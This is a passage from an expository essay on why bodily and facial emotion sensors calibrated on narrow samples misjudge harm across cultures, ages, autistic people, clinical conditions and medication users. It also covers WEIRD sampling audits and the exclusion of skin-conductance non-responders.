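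In a 2013 EEG study of Asian and European American participants, Asuka Murata, Jason Moser and Shinobu Kitayama measured the late positive potential, a slow change in voltage that is usually larger when a picture is emotionally significant. When participants tried to hide their emotions, the response to unpleasant pictures became smaller in the Asian group but not in the European American group. The Asian participants may have reduced their emotional response as well as its display, or paid less attention to the pictures. Either explanation would be a problem for a detector trained on European Americans, because trying to hide emotions would affect its readings differently in the Asian group.

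Given these studies, a single correction for suppression is unlikely to suit everyone. They are less useful for estimating how large each group's correction should be, because one measured blood pressure, one used questionnaires and one recorded brain activity.

### Two equally distressed viewers

A camera and a skin sensor can rank the same two viewers in opposite order, as an example with invented numbers shows. Viewers A and B both feel distress of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A shows all of it, and B shows a quarter. The camera's score is the distress multiplied by the share shown, so A scores 6 and B scores 1.5. The skin sensor counts brief rises in conductance. Each viewer has 2 a minute at rest, and the distress adds 4. B's effort to hide it adds another 2, so the sensor counts 6 a minute for A and 8 for B.

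| Viewer | Distress felt | Camera score | Skin responses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 |

If the camera flags scores of 4 or more and the skin sensor flags readings of 7 or more, the camera flags only A and the skin sensor flags only B. Neither instrument shows that A and B are equally distressed.

A designer could bring B's skin reading down to 6, matching A's, by subtracting 2 from the reading of anyone with a still face, but this would make viewer C's reading too low. C feels the same distress as A and B and hides as much of it as B, but does so from long habit and without extra arousal. C's uncorrected reading is already 6, and the correction would lower it to 4. The designer also can't tell from a still face whether someone is suppressing distress, feels none, or has another reason for showing little, as with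 autistic people who mask their natural expressions.

### Being watched in the laboratory

Researchers usually collect calibration recordings from volunteers who know they are being studied, so the volunteers have an audience even when they sit alone in the room. In experiments by Fridlund and colleagues, people who were alone smiled more when they believed a friend was taking part elsewhere. In a 1991 experiment with a pleasant video, they smiled almost as much when they thought a friend was watching it in another room as when the friend sat with them, and the differences in smiling did not match differences in the emotions they reported. Other teams have found similar effects, though strangers can reduce expressions that friends increase.

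Friesen, and later Matsumoto and Kupperbusch, hid their cameras to make volunteers less self-conscious. Self-consciousness is harder to reduce when volunteers wear eye-tracking glasses or an EEG headset, as they did in the study of sexist memes. A volunteer who finds a sexist joke funny may hold back a laugh in a laboratory that studies sexism, and one who finds it upsetting may try to look professional.

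If volunteers suppress more in the laboratory than people do at home, the camera threshold will be too low and the skin threshold too high. If everyone in the calibration population behaves like B, distress of 6 produces a camera score of 1.5 and a skin reading of 8, and a designer who wants to detect that much distress will set the thresholds there. At home, where people let their feelings show, the camera would flag distress of only 1.5, and the skin sensor would miss A.

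## Age, neurotype and clinical condition

A calibration population can differ from everyone else in age, neurotype and clinical condition as well as culture. A four-year-old may not understand a threat that frightens an adult, while a 75-year-old may understand it but his heart may hardly speed up. An autistic woman may keep her face still out of habit, and heart medication may keep a man's pulse low. These differences affect different steps between an event and its harm score. A designer may be able to adjust for a slow pulse, but cannot adjust for a child's failure to notice a danger, because she had no reaction to measure.

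### What children and older people take from an event

In an experiment published in 1986, the American communication researcher Joanne Cantor and her colleagues studied what frightens children on television by showing them an episode of *The Incredible Hulk*. In it, a gentle scientist turns into a green giant who rescues people. Preschoolers reported the most fear after the transformation, when the hero looked like a monster. Children aged nine to eleven were more afraid beforehand, while he was still a man in danger.

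Small children worry less than older people about threats they have to imagine. After an American network showed *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, Cantor's team telephoned parents. Children under 12 were reportedly much less disturbed than teenagers, and the parents were the most disturbed. A standard based on four-year-olds' reactions might therefore rate a program about a green giant as more harmful than a film about nuclear war.

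Those findings come from what children and parents said. Bodily recordings can mislead in another way, because children get used to violence. In 1977 Margaret Hanratty Thomas and colleagues showed eight- to ten-year-olds either a violent police drama or an exciting volleyball match, followed by a videotape of real aggression. The children who had seen the drama showed weaker skin responses to the real aggression. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether the change lasts. If it does, many parents would regard it as part of the harm, even though it would look like an improvement in skin recordings.

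Researchers also have good ethical reasons for not showing children the most frightening material. *Tearjerkers may leave some eyes dry* (Rauers, Knitter and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,843 ratings of film clips by 99 people in Berlin aged 12 to 80. The adolescents saw none of the 12 clips meant to cause fear. A designer setting a threshold for frightening content will therefore have the least data on young viewers, the group such thresholds are most often meant to protect.

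The choice of clips also depended on a small group's judgement. Nine members of the research team, six of them aged 20 to 30, rated how well each clip would provoke the intended emotion across age groups. Their ratings agreed poorly, so the team reviewed all the clips in meetings.

Older adults reported stronger sadness, anger, happiness and fear than young adults did. Adolescents did not report stronger feelings than young adults, although Rauers and colleagues had expected them to. Age group and type of film together explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between individual viewers and individual clips explained 42%.

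Older people may also attend to different parts of the same event. The "positivity effect" is a tendency of older adults to favour positive over negative material in attention and memory more than younger adults do. Reed, Chan and Mikels (2014), in *Meta-Analysis of the Age-Related Positivity Effect*, pooled 100 studies with 7,129 participants and found the effect reliable, though it depended on the methods and the people studied. Several teams have failed to replicate it, according to *The relationship between attentional processing of emotional information and personality*. Where the effect occurs, it would distort a measure based on gaze. For example, an older woman might read an insult and then look away, and the eye tracker would record only a short glance.

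### Ageing bodies

In 1991 Levenson, Laura Carstensen and colleagues gave the posed-face task to 20 people aged 71 to 83 and also had them relive emotional memories. Their bodies changed in much the same patterns as younger people's, but the changes were smaller. The emotions they reported while reliving memories were about as intense as younger people's. In 2000 Tsai, Levenson and Carstensen showed sad and amusing films to older and younger viewers. The older viewers' hearts and blood vessels reacted less, but their reported feelings did not differ from those of the younger viewers.

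Laboratory films and posed faces may not represent ordinary life. *Age Differences in Physiological Reactivity to Daily Emotional Experiences* (Park, Gordon and Mendes, 2023) used 134,723 reports that 14,436 people made during their normal days. Heart rate and blood pressure again reacted less in older people. The sample is far larger than those in the laboratory studies, but nobody controlled what happened to the participants, so some of the older people's bad moments may have been milder. Older people also reported positive emotions more often.

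*Positive and Detached Reappraisal of Threatening Music in Younger and Older Adults* avoids this problem because everyone heard the same kind of excerpts. The 34 older listeners rated themselves about as aroused as the 35 younger ones (5.5 against 5.3 on a nine-point scale), but their average skin conductance response was about half as large (0.08 against 0.17 microsiemens). The older listeners also found the music somewhat less unpleasant, so their smaller response may partly reflect a different feeling. Heart rate and facial muscle activity did not differ significantly between the groups.

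The standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.13, which means many listeners did not match their group's average. If the readings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen older listener would have a larger response than a randomly chosen younger one about 32% of the time. A threshold of 0.12 would flag about 63% of the younger listeners and 37% of the older ones.

Doubling every older person's reading would make the averages match but create new errors. An older listener who reacted strongly, with a reading of 0.20, would get a corrected score of 0.40, which is higher than about 96% of the younger listeners would score.

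The correction might not work for other situations either. *Age-Related Differences in Cardiac Autonomic Control at Resting State* reports that older people's heart rates reacted more strongly than younger people's to mental tasks, although the changes were small and the researchers advise caution. *Interoception in Old Age* cites studies that disagree on whether older people's bodily reactions to emotional material are weaker than younger people's, stronger or similar. Ageing changes the blood vessels, the heart's response to adrenaline and the output of the sweat glands, possibly at different rates. A correction for skin conductance is therefore little help in working out the right correction for heart rate.

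### Autistic people and the sensors

Many autistic people have sensory over-responsiveness, meaning that ordinary sounds, lights or textures cause them unusual distress. In 2015 Shulamite Green and colleagues scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic young people while exposing them to mildly unpleasant noise and scratchy wool. Autistic participants with high over-responsiveness showed stronger responses in sensory regions and the amygdala, which helps process threat, and their responses faded less with repetition. A flickering video or a tight EEG headset may upset such a viewer more than the meme on the screen.

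Recording bodily reactions is appealing when people can't easily describe their distress. In *Investigating the Autonomic Nervous System Response to Anxiety in Children with Autism*, Kushki, Drumm and colleagues (2013) wanted a sign of anxiety that required neither language nor visible behaviour. With a reliable one, a carer could tell that a non-speaking child was frightened. But finding one requires knowing how autistic children's bodies usually react, and the evidence on that is inconsistent.

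*Effects of weekly low-frequency rTMS on autonomic measures in children with autism* lists conflicting results for skin conductance. One team found a higher resting level in autistic children but no difference in their reactions to sounds. Others found weaker reactions to social sights and sounds, and others found that reactions did not fade normally when researchers repeated the same stimulus. This last result would matter in a session of 100 or more memes, because the later memes would look worse in the recordings of a viewer whose reactions don't fade than in other viewers' recordings.

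Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the same heart-rate data. Kushki, Brian and colleagues (2014), in *Functional autonomic nervous system profile in children with autism spectrum disorder*, recorded 40 autistic and 34 non-autistic children during tasks that involved anxiety, attention, self-control and social understanding. They reported a blunted response to social anxiety, mainly because the autistic children reacted less to public speaking. *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children Is Not Associated With Abnormal Autonomic Nervous* objects that heart rate rose in both groups, and interprets this as a sign of healthy function. Both interpretations can be right, since a smaller rise may be healthy but would still fall below a threshold based on the non-autistic children.

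The same review reports that autistic groups often have a higher heart rate at rest and during a task. Suppose one child's pulse rises from 80 to 90 and another's rises from 95 to 105. A fixed threshold of 100 flags only the second child, although both pulses rose by the same amount. Subtracting each child's resting rate solves this problem only if the resting rates are comparable, and they aren't if one child was already anxious about the sensors when the resting rate was measured.

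Some of the conflict between studies probably comes from their methods. *Parasympathetic Response Profiles Related to Social Functioning in Young Children* notes that researchers have studied children of different ages and used different stimuli. Autistic people also differ a great deal from one another. In *Atypical sympathetic arousal in children with autism spectrum disorder*, Panju, Brian and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for subgroups among 38 autistic children instead of treating them as one population. A designer who adds a single "autism correction" to a program would ignore this variation.

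### Depression, trauma and psychopathy

For depression, the best summary is *A meta-analysis of emotional reactivity in major depressive disorder* (2008), which combined 19 laboratory comparisons of depressed and healthy people. Depressed people reacted 0.53 standard deviations less to pleasant material and 0.25 standard deviations less to unpleasant material. The results were similar for reported feelings, outward expression and physiology.

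The smaller figure matters more for a harm measure but is also more disputed. *Rethinking the risk for depression using the RDoC* finds consistent evidence for weak reactions to pleasant material but mixed evidence for unpleasant material. In *Major Depression Is Not Associated with Blunting of Aversive Responses*, Grillon, Franco-Chaves and colleagues (2013) measured how strongly 28 depressed patients and 28 other people startled under threat of electric shock. The patients' startle responses were not reduced. *Interoceptive sensibility differentiates the predictive pattern of emotional reactivity on depression* notes that when researchers ask depressed people about their days, they sometimes find stronger negative reactions than in other people. A film about a stranger may not engage a depressed person who would be badly hurt by a friend's remark.

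Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) often has the opposite effect, especially when something recalls the trauma. A car backfiring can mean danger to someone who has survived a shooting, so the difference begins with how the person appraises the event. The studies reviewed in *Apples and oranges* found exaggerated bodily reactions to trauma-related images and descriptions in people with PTSD. In *Acute dissociation and cardiac reactivity to script-driven imagery in trauma-related disorders*, patients' average heart rate rose from 80.5 to 89.9 beats a minute when they heard descriptions of traumatic events. The pulse in their fingers also shrank, the same change McDuff and Kapoor used to teach their simulated car.

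*Autonomic dysfunction in posttraumatic stress disorder indexed by heart rate variability* pools comparisons of people with and without PTSD. Resting heart rate was 0.78 standard deviations higher in people with PTSD, across 18 studies with 952 people. During stressful tasks the difference was 0.41 standard deviations, but only four studies with 187 people measured it. The paper's prediction intervals estimate where the result of a new, similar study would fall. They run from −0.56 to 2.13 at rest and from −0.24 to 1.05 under stress, so a new study might find no difference or a lower heart rate in people with PTSD.

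The choice of sensor also affects the result. In *Tools for translational neuroscience*, people with PTSD startled more than others while learning which signals predicted something unpleasant, but their skin conductance did not differ significantly. *Psychophysiological characteristics of pediatric posttraumatic stress disorder during script-driven traumatic imagery* reports that children and adolescents with PTSD had a stronger response in the frowning muscle (by 0.79 standard deviations) but did not differ significantly on the other measures. The study had about 38 participants, so it could easily have missed moderate differences in heart rate or sweating.

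More trauma doesn't always produce a stronger bodily reaction. According to *Emotional Mental Imagery as Simulation of Reality*, patients with severe PTSD after several traumas had weaker heart, skin and startle responses than patients who had experienced a single trauma. A conference abstract in *Oral and Posters, June 7* likewise describes under-arousal in people whose trauma began early and lasted a long time. If these findings hold, a measure that treats a stronger reaction as a sign of greater harm could rank the most badly hurt people as the least affected.

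Psychopathy, a pattern of traits that includes callousness and shallow emotion, is commonly thought to weaken bodily reactions. *Born this way* cites a meta-analysis of 95 studies by Michael Lorber, who linked psychopathy to lower skin conductance at rest and during tasks and to weaker skin responses. He found no significant effect for heart rate. *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression, psychopathy* (2022) covers 101 studies of severe antisocial behaviour and reports effects in both directions. The effects were largest for psychopathy and for the most violent offenders, and they depended on the task and on how researchers calculated the measures.

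In *Dimensional Assessment of Psychopathy and Its Relationship with Physiological Responses*, juvenile offenders with more of the core psychopathic personality traits had higher peaks in skin conductance when they saw pictures meant to arouse empathy. The paper suggests that unpleasant pictures may have attracted them. A skin conductance sensor would record attraction and horror in the same way. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, found no association between psychopathy and performance on emotional tasks, but they covered only eight studies and left out physiological data. Their result weakens the idea of a general emotional deficit in psychopathy but does not settle whether skin responses are weaker.

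Even a reliable average difference leaves most people in two groups looking alike. If both groups' readings follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the curves overlap by:

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d / 2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An overlap of 100% would mean that the groups had identical readings.

| Comparison | Difference in averages (standard deviations) | Overlap |
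|---|---|---|
| Depressed people, reactions to unpleasant material | 0.25 lower | 90% |
| Depressed people, reactions to pleasant material | 0.53 lower | 79% |
| People with PTSD, heart rate under stress | 0.41 higher | 84% |
| People with PTSD, heart rate at rest | 0.78 higher | 70% |
| Older adults, skin response to threatening music | 0.67 lower | 74% |

These overlaps are so large that nobody could diagnose depression from a weak reaction, and a designer who knew a person's diagnosis would learn little about how strongly that person will react.

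### Feelings that are hard to identify

Some people have strong emotions but struggle to say what they are, which is one form of alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. *Investigating alexithymia in autism* (Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia, 2019) combined 15 studies covering 366 autistic and 348 non-autistic people. On a standard questionnaire, about 50% of the autistic people scored as alexithymic, compared with 5% of the non-autistic people. The average scores of the two groups differed by 1.51 standard deviations, far more than any difference in the table above.

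Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed in 2013 that many of the emotional difficulties attributed to autism come from co-occurring alexithymia. If so, an autistic person without alexithymia should recognise emotions about as well as anyone else, while a non-autistic person with alexithymia should have trouble recognising them. Researchers can test this by measuring both traits and checking which one predicts the difficulty.

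In studies cited by Kinnaird and colleagues, alexithymia rather than autism predicted difficulty in recognising emotion in faces, voices and music. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* describes similar results. *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production* reports that participants' own facial expressions varied with alexithymia but not with autistic traits. That study's direct comparison between diagnostic groups was less clear, because the autistic group showed more neutral expressions but no fewer negative ones, and the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

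Other evidence goes against the hypothesis. In *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, adolescents with more autistic traits had more trouble recognising emotions, and alexithymia did not explain this. However, parents filled in the questionnaires, and they may not know how well their teenager can identify feelings. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* also describes the research on empathy as divided. Bird and Cook's account seems to explain a good deal in adults but is less well supported in younger people. Most of the tests also concern reading other people's emotions, not the bodily reactions that a harm measure would record.

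*The Impact of a Novel Mimicry Task for Increasing Emotion Recognition* distinguishes two possible forms of alexithymia. In one, people have weak emotional reactions, and in the other, they have typical reactions but can't easily interpret them. A pulse sensor might help the second group by showing them that they are tense, but it would have little to detect in the first.

Researchers have looked for the cause in interoception, the sensing of one's own internal bodily state. In the most common test, people count their heartbeats without touching their pulse, while a monitor counts them too:

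accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues found that low accuracy was associated with alexithymia rather than with autism. That same year, Sarah Garfinkel and colleagues reported that autistic adults were less accurate on average than others but rated themselves as more aware of their bodies. Those with a larger gap between confidence and accuracy tended to be more anxious.

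The heartbeat counting test has a serious flaw, because people can score well without feeling their heartbeat. Someone who counts once a second will reach 60 in a minute. If their heart beat 70 times, their accuracy is 1 − 10/70, or 86%. In a 2018 experiment, Olivier Desmedt and colleagues told people to count only the beats they actually felt, and accuracy fell sharply. The link between alexithymia and interoception may be real, but heartbeat counting is weak evidence for it.

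People who can't rely on inner sensations may use other clues to tell what they feel. *Alexithymia in autism* reports that some autistic people, when asked how they know when they are happy, mention laughing or a birthday. These are sensible answers, but they make it harder to check a sensor against self-report. If a person reports no distress while their skin conductance rises, the report could be wrong, or the arousal could be unrelated to distress. *A working taxonomy for describing the sensory differences of autism* therefore treats bodily reactions and feelings as separate things to measure, and warns against inferring one from the other alone.

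### Faces that do not follow feelings

In *Physiological and communicative emotional disconcordance in children on the autism spectrum*, Finkel, Sah and colleagues (2024) mildly frustrated 41 autistic and 39 non-autistic children. Preschoolers got a transparent container of toys with the lid screwed on too tightly, and older children got a locked box and the wrong keys. The experimenter then left the room for a few minutes while sensors recorded the children's heart rates. The researchers scored signs of fear, sadness and anger in the children's faces, voices and movements.

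The autistic and non-autistic children did not differ on average in heart rate or in how much distress they showed. Among the non-autistic children, heart rate was associated with vocal expressions in the preschoolers and with facial and bodily expressions in the older children. Among the autistic children, it was not associated with expression at either age. A teacher who looked for distress in an autistic child's face could therefore miss it, which is why Finkel and colleagues recommend wearable sensors.

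The finding needs to be tested in a larger sample, because each combination of age and diagnosis had only about 20 children. In a group that small, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.44 to be statistically significant. A correlation can easily be significant in one small group and not in another even when the two groups don't truly differ. The researchers estimate that they would have needed 50 children per group.

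Some autistic people also hide their natural expressions on purpose, which they call masking or camouflaging. In a 2017 study by Laura Hull and colleagues, many of the 92 autistic adults said they masked to fit in or connect with others, and that it exhausted them. A camera could score someone as relaxed while they are copying a colleague's smile or forcing eye contact through a painful conversation.

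Clinicians have often described unusual expressions in autism as a communication deficit. In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that non-autistic people also fail to understand autistic people, and he called this mutual misunderstanding the "double empathy problem". On his view, a teacher who misses an autistic child's distress has a communication problem too. The deficit interpretation has some practical value, because a child whom nobody understands may benefit from learning a clearer way to ask for help. Under the difference interpretation, the teacher could also learn the child's signs.

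In 2016, Rebecca Brewer and colleagues tested how well people recognised posed facial expressions. Both autistic and non-autistic viewers had more difficulty with autistic people's expressions than with non-autistic people's. If autistic people shared a distinct style of expression, autistic viewers should have recognised it well, so the result suggests that the expressions varied from one individual to another. It doesn't show that the expressions were defective, but a designer could not fix a camera that reads expressions simply by calibrating it on a separate group of autistic people.

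Parkinson's disease gradually destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, and many patients' faces become stiff and show little emotion even when they feel amused or afraid. Relatives and doctors may mistake the still face for boredom or depression. Depression is common in Parkinson's, so they can't tell from the face alone whether a patient is depressed. The disease can also damage the autonomic nerves, so a pulse or skin sensor may not be a reliable substitute for a camera.

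People born with Möbius syndrome usually can't smile or frown because the nerves that control the face did not develop properly. Many express themselves through their voices and gestures instead. Bell's palsy typically weakens one side of the face for a few weeks or months, so a patient's smile may raise only one corner of the mouth. That is also the textbook expression of contempt, and a program trained to recognize it might label the smile as contempt.

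### Damaged nerves and medicines

A sensor on the body can also miss a reaction when nerve damage blocks the signal. Long-standing diabetes sometimes damages the autonomic nerves (autonomic neuropathy). The resting pulse may become fast and barely vary, and the feet may stop sweating. A patient who hears devastating news could therefore show little or no change on a heart monitor and a skin sensor on the foot.

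Heart transplants are a clear case because surgeons have to cut the nerves to the heart. The new heart usually beats fast at rest and speeds up slowly, since it depends on adrenaline carried in the blood. A program that measures heart rate for a few seconds after each meme would detect almost no change, even in a recipient who was furious.

Medicines produce milder versions of the same problem. Doctors prescribe beta-blockers for conditions including irregular heartbeat and migraine, and some musicians take them for stage fright. One of these drugs is propranolol, which Gray and colleagues used in their experiment on moral judgement. A violinist who has taken a beta-blocker may have a steady pulse while she worries about every note, but her palms can still sweat because sweat glands respond to a different chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Some antidepressants and bladder medicines block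 acetylcholine, so a person taking one may instead have a racing heart and dry hands.

Researchers can ask volunteers about their medicines, then exclude those who take any or adjust for the effects. Excluding them gives cleaner recordings, but the resulting standard comes from people who have healthy nerves and take no prescription medicines, and it will apply to many people with nerve problems and prescriptions.

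### Quiet bodies and reactive bodies

Given these differences, anyone who measures harm by bodily reactions may wrongly conclude that a person was unharmed because their body reacted little, or that the material is harmful because their body reacted strongly.

As a rough illustration, suppose a threshold detects 80% of upset healthy adults and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones, and that readings follow bell curves. In a group whose reactions are weaker by 0.25 standard deviations, like the average for depressed people, it would detect about 72% of upset people. With a gap of 0.67, as in older people's skin responses to the music, it would detect about 57%. In a group whose calm readings are higher by 0.41, the gap found in PTSD during stress, it would wrongly flag about 19% of calm people.

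Moving the threshold would reduce one error and increase the other. Separate thresholds might help if the system knew each person's age and medical history, but many people belong to several groups. For example, in a 75-year-old with PTSD who takes a beta-blocker, PTSD could raise the reading while age and the drug could lower it.

When a system records only its calibration population, the errors affect the standard rather than individual readings. The things that hurt people with autonomic neuropathy then have no influence on the standard, because researchers either excluded these people or counted their flat recordings as evidence that the material was harmless. A highly reactive volunteer has the opposite effect. In a group of 16, one person with a strong fear of dogs could noticeably raise the average reaction to every picture that contains a dog.

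### Vulnerability or noise

Statisticians often remove or shrink extreme readings so that one person doesn't distort an average. That is reasonable when measuring how a typical viewer reacts to a picture of a dog. But suppose 20 people watch a video of fireworks, and one is a war veteran whose pulse rises by 20 beats a minute while nobody else reacts. The average rise is one beat. Removing his reading lowers the average to zero and leaves no sign that the video affected anyone.

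The veteran's reaction reflects something true about him, not a measurement error, and a friend choosing what to watch with him would want to know about it. The eggshell-skull rule would protect him if someone carelessly injured him, whereas Feinberg gave less weight to unusual susceptibility only in cases of offence. The veteran's pulse may be a good reason to warn him about the video, but it is a weak reason to ban fireworks.

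Strong reactions can also indicate a risk before any serious harm has occurred. *Predicting post-trauma stress symptoms from pre-trauma psychophysiologic reactivity, personality traits* reports that trainee firefighters with stronger blink and skin responses to loud tones developed more stress symptoms after a later traumatic event. The tones were not traumatic and did not cause those symptoms, but the trainees' reactions to them helped predict who would be vulnerable to trauma, which is useful to an employer planning support.

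A strong reaction can be part of getting better. In exposure therapy, a common treatment for PTSD, patients revisit frightening memories with a therapist's help until the memories become easier to bear. Their hearts may race during early sessions. A system that equated reaction with harm would recommend stopping, and following that recommendation could deprive the patient of an effective treatment.

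Patients' own accounts may also disagree with laboratory recordings. In *Psychological and neurophysiological measures of emotion dysregulation in borderline personality disorder*, people with PTSD or borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, reported serious difficulty controlling their emotions. Yet when researchers asked them to regulate their responses to pictures, their brain recordings and ratings did not differ from those of healthy volunteers. The pictures were unrelated to the patients' traumas, so the task may have missed the situations they struggle with. Discarding the patients' reports because their recordings looked normal would mean trusting a few minutes of looking at pictures over their experience of living with these difficulties.

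## Who is recruited into the studies and who is excluded

To be included in a set of emotion recordings, a person usually has to live near a laboratory, volunteer, pass a health screening and produce a signal the sensor can read. Each requirement excludes some groups more often than others. Researchers usually describe the people they include in much more detail than the people left out.

### Audits of psychology samples

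In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett checked where the samples came from in studies that six leading American journals published between 2003 and 2007. The United States supplied 68% of them. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reports that Western countries, including the United States, supplied 96% but have only 12% of the world's population. Most of the American samples in the main social psychology journal consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

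Henrich and colleagues introduced the acronym WEIRD and argued that these people are unusual as well as over-represented. In experiments on fairness, spatial reasoning and moral reasoning, among other topics, WEIRD participants were often at one extreme of the human range. Later audits show slow change:

| Audit | Journals | Samples from the United States | Samples from the West as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
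| Arnett | Six American, 2003–2007 | 68% | 96% |
| Thalmayer and colleagues | The same six, 2014–2018 | 62% | About 93% |
| Petrutiu and colleagues | Five British, 2021–2023 | 17.7% | 67.6%, with 13.1% unstated |

Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, attribute most of the shift away from American samples in the American journals to more samples from Europe. Africa, Latin America and the Middle East still each supplied 1% or less of the samples. Another team looked at more journals over a longer period and found a slightly faster move away from American samples and authors. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) replied that this comparison did not show whether the new samples and authors came from poorer countries or from other rich ones.

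The most recent figures come from *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,293 samples. They look much better than the American figures, partly because some samples had no stated country. Among those that did, about 78% were Western. The team also counted a study once for every country it covered, so a survey of 30 countries would add 30 samples. Only 15 samples came from Africa. Researchers reported participants' race for 37% of samples, which makes it hard to check whether a finding holds across racial groups.

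Missing information may also explain why two sources disagree about the WEIRD share of participants in the journal *Psychological Science*. *Beyond WEIRD*, a 2020 review by Coren Apicella, Ara Norenzayan and Joseph Henrich, cites an audit that puts the share at roughly 95% in 2014 and 2017. Petrutiu and colleagues cite the same audit for a figure of "over 70%" in 2017. By then, one study in four gave no information about its population. If the 95% figure covers only the other three-quarters, it is equivalent to about 71% of the total.

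These audits cover psychology in general, and emotion research may draw on somewhat more diverse participants. *Beyond WEIRD* cites the emotion researchers Zachary Witkower and Jessica Tracy, who argue that their field has long taken diverse populations seriously. That is true of research on faces but much less so of research on the autonomic nervous system.

Henrich and colleagues think it is reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that people vary little, or if the sample lies near the middle of the human range. Basic vision might meet the first condition. They used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, as an example of cultural variation. But Inzlicht's *keep cognitive psychology weird* describes newer work by Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone that challenges this example. Many animals see the illusion too, so it probably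 doesn't depend on growing up in a particular culture.

Bodily reactions to insults and jokes don't clearly meet either condition. The few comparisons suggest that the strength of reactions varies, and nobody has measured a broad enough range of people to know what reaction is typical. Henrich and colleagues left emotional expressiveness out of their review because researchers already expected it to vary. Their paper is a good reason to test emotion measures on more people, but it doesn't show that WEIRD people's bodies react unusually.

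A designer could also limit the claim to the people studied. Replication Index's *It is OK to be a WEIRD science* argues that studying WEIRD people is fine as long as researchers claim nothing about anyone else. By that standard, a harm measure calibrated on Spanish students could be presented as a measure for Spanish students only. But the essay warns against mixing a few other people into the sample and reporting one average. Its example is a pooled analysis of mindfulness therapy in which the strongest results came mostly from Iran and China, so the overall average was too high for Western patients and too low for Iranian and Chinese ones.

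### What Many Labs 2 found

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) provides the best evidence that narrow samples do little damage. It repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, testing each finding at about half of 125 sites. If culture mattered a great deal, the results should have differed from place to place.

The results depended more on which finding a laboratory tested than on where the laboratory was. Of the 28 findings, 15 replicated in the original direction. The size of the effect varied significantly between sites for 11, but the estimated spread of true effects exceeded 0.20 standard deviations for only one. An exploratory comparison of more and less WEIRD countries also found little difference.

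Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argue that the project was a weak test of culture. Americans made up 39% of the participants, and the sites elsewhere recruited mainly through universities, so volunteers in India or Nigeria probably resembled American students more than most people in those countries do. 91% of the samples scored below 0.15 on a scale of cultural distance from the United States that runs to about 0.3. The project also sorted countries into two groups, sometimes oddly. For example, it put Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay.

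There is also a mathematical reason for the small differences. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran simulations in which an effect shrinks as cultural distance from the United States grows:

effect in a country = effect in the US × (1 − influence of culture × distance / greatest distance)

If culture has a strong influence (1 in the formula), an effect of 0.5 in the United States disappears in the most distant country, leaving a gap of 0.5. But the median effect in *Many Labs 2* was just 0.15. If culture eliminated an effect of that size, the gap would be only 0.15, which is hard to detect, and an effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't vary between countries.

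The critics include all three researchers who introduced the term WEIRD, so they have a stake in the question. But they also reanalysed the data with a better measure of cultural distance and report that this barely changed the original conclusions. Many Labs 2 is fair evidence that quite a few psychological effects are similar among students and internet users in different countries.

The project provides much less evidence about emotion sensors. The 28 findings came from questionnaires and judgement tasks, and the project did not record anyone's pulse or sweat. It also compared differences between conditions, whereas a harm threshold depends on absolute levels. Suppose people at one site give a threatening picture an average score of 60 and a neutral picture 50, while people at another site give them 40 and 30. If the standard deviation is 20 at both sites, the effect size is 0.5 at both,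 and an analysis of effect sizes would find no variation between the sites. But a program that flags scores above 55 would flag the threatening picture at the first site and nothing at the second.

*Beyond WEIRD* describes an online study of moral judgements with more than a million participants. In every country, participants were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several when the person was used as a means than when the death was a side effect. But their overall willingness to sacrifice one person varied substantially between countries. The participants had all sought out moral dilemmas on the internet, so the full range is probably wider than the study found.

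### People the sensors lose

Some volunteers come to the laboratory but produce no usable data, as many did in the lifeboat study. If everyone's data were equally likely to be lost, these losses would only make the results less precise.

Some people's skin conductance hardly rises even after a loud noise or a mild shock. These "non-responders" are commonly estimated to make up about a tenth of healthy people. Many researchers exclude them, often by requiring a minimum rise of between 0.01 and 0.05 microsiemens. The choice of minimum matters because the older listeners in the study of threatening music had an average response of only 0.08. In 2019, Tina Lonsdorf and colleagues found that researchers studying learned fear used many different exclusion rules, so one laboratory could include a person whom another would exclude.

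The losses also differ by race. In 1963 Laverne Johnson and Norman Corah reported that Black participants had higher skin resistance, and so lower conductance, than white participants. In 2017 Alexandra Kredlow and colleagues pooled older data from several American laboratories and found that African Americans had lower skin conductance and produced measurable signals less often. The cause is unclear. Sweat glands, the thickness of the outer skin, room temperature or how comfortable people feel with the experimenter may play a part, and race is at best a rough stand-in for any of these.

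Excluding non-responders can hide differences between groups. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two groups have ten people each, and everyone who responds shows a rise of 0.20 microsiemens. One person in group A and four in group B don't respond, so the true averages are 0.18 and 0.12. Once researchers remove the non-responders, both averages are 0.20. A threshold based on that figure will miss any distress in four of the ten members of group B. Exclusion makes sense when an electrode has come loose, but a flat reading from a working sensor is data about the person. Researchers can check the electrode by asking the person to take a deep breath, which normally produces a response.

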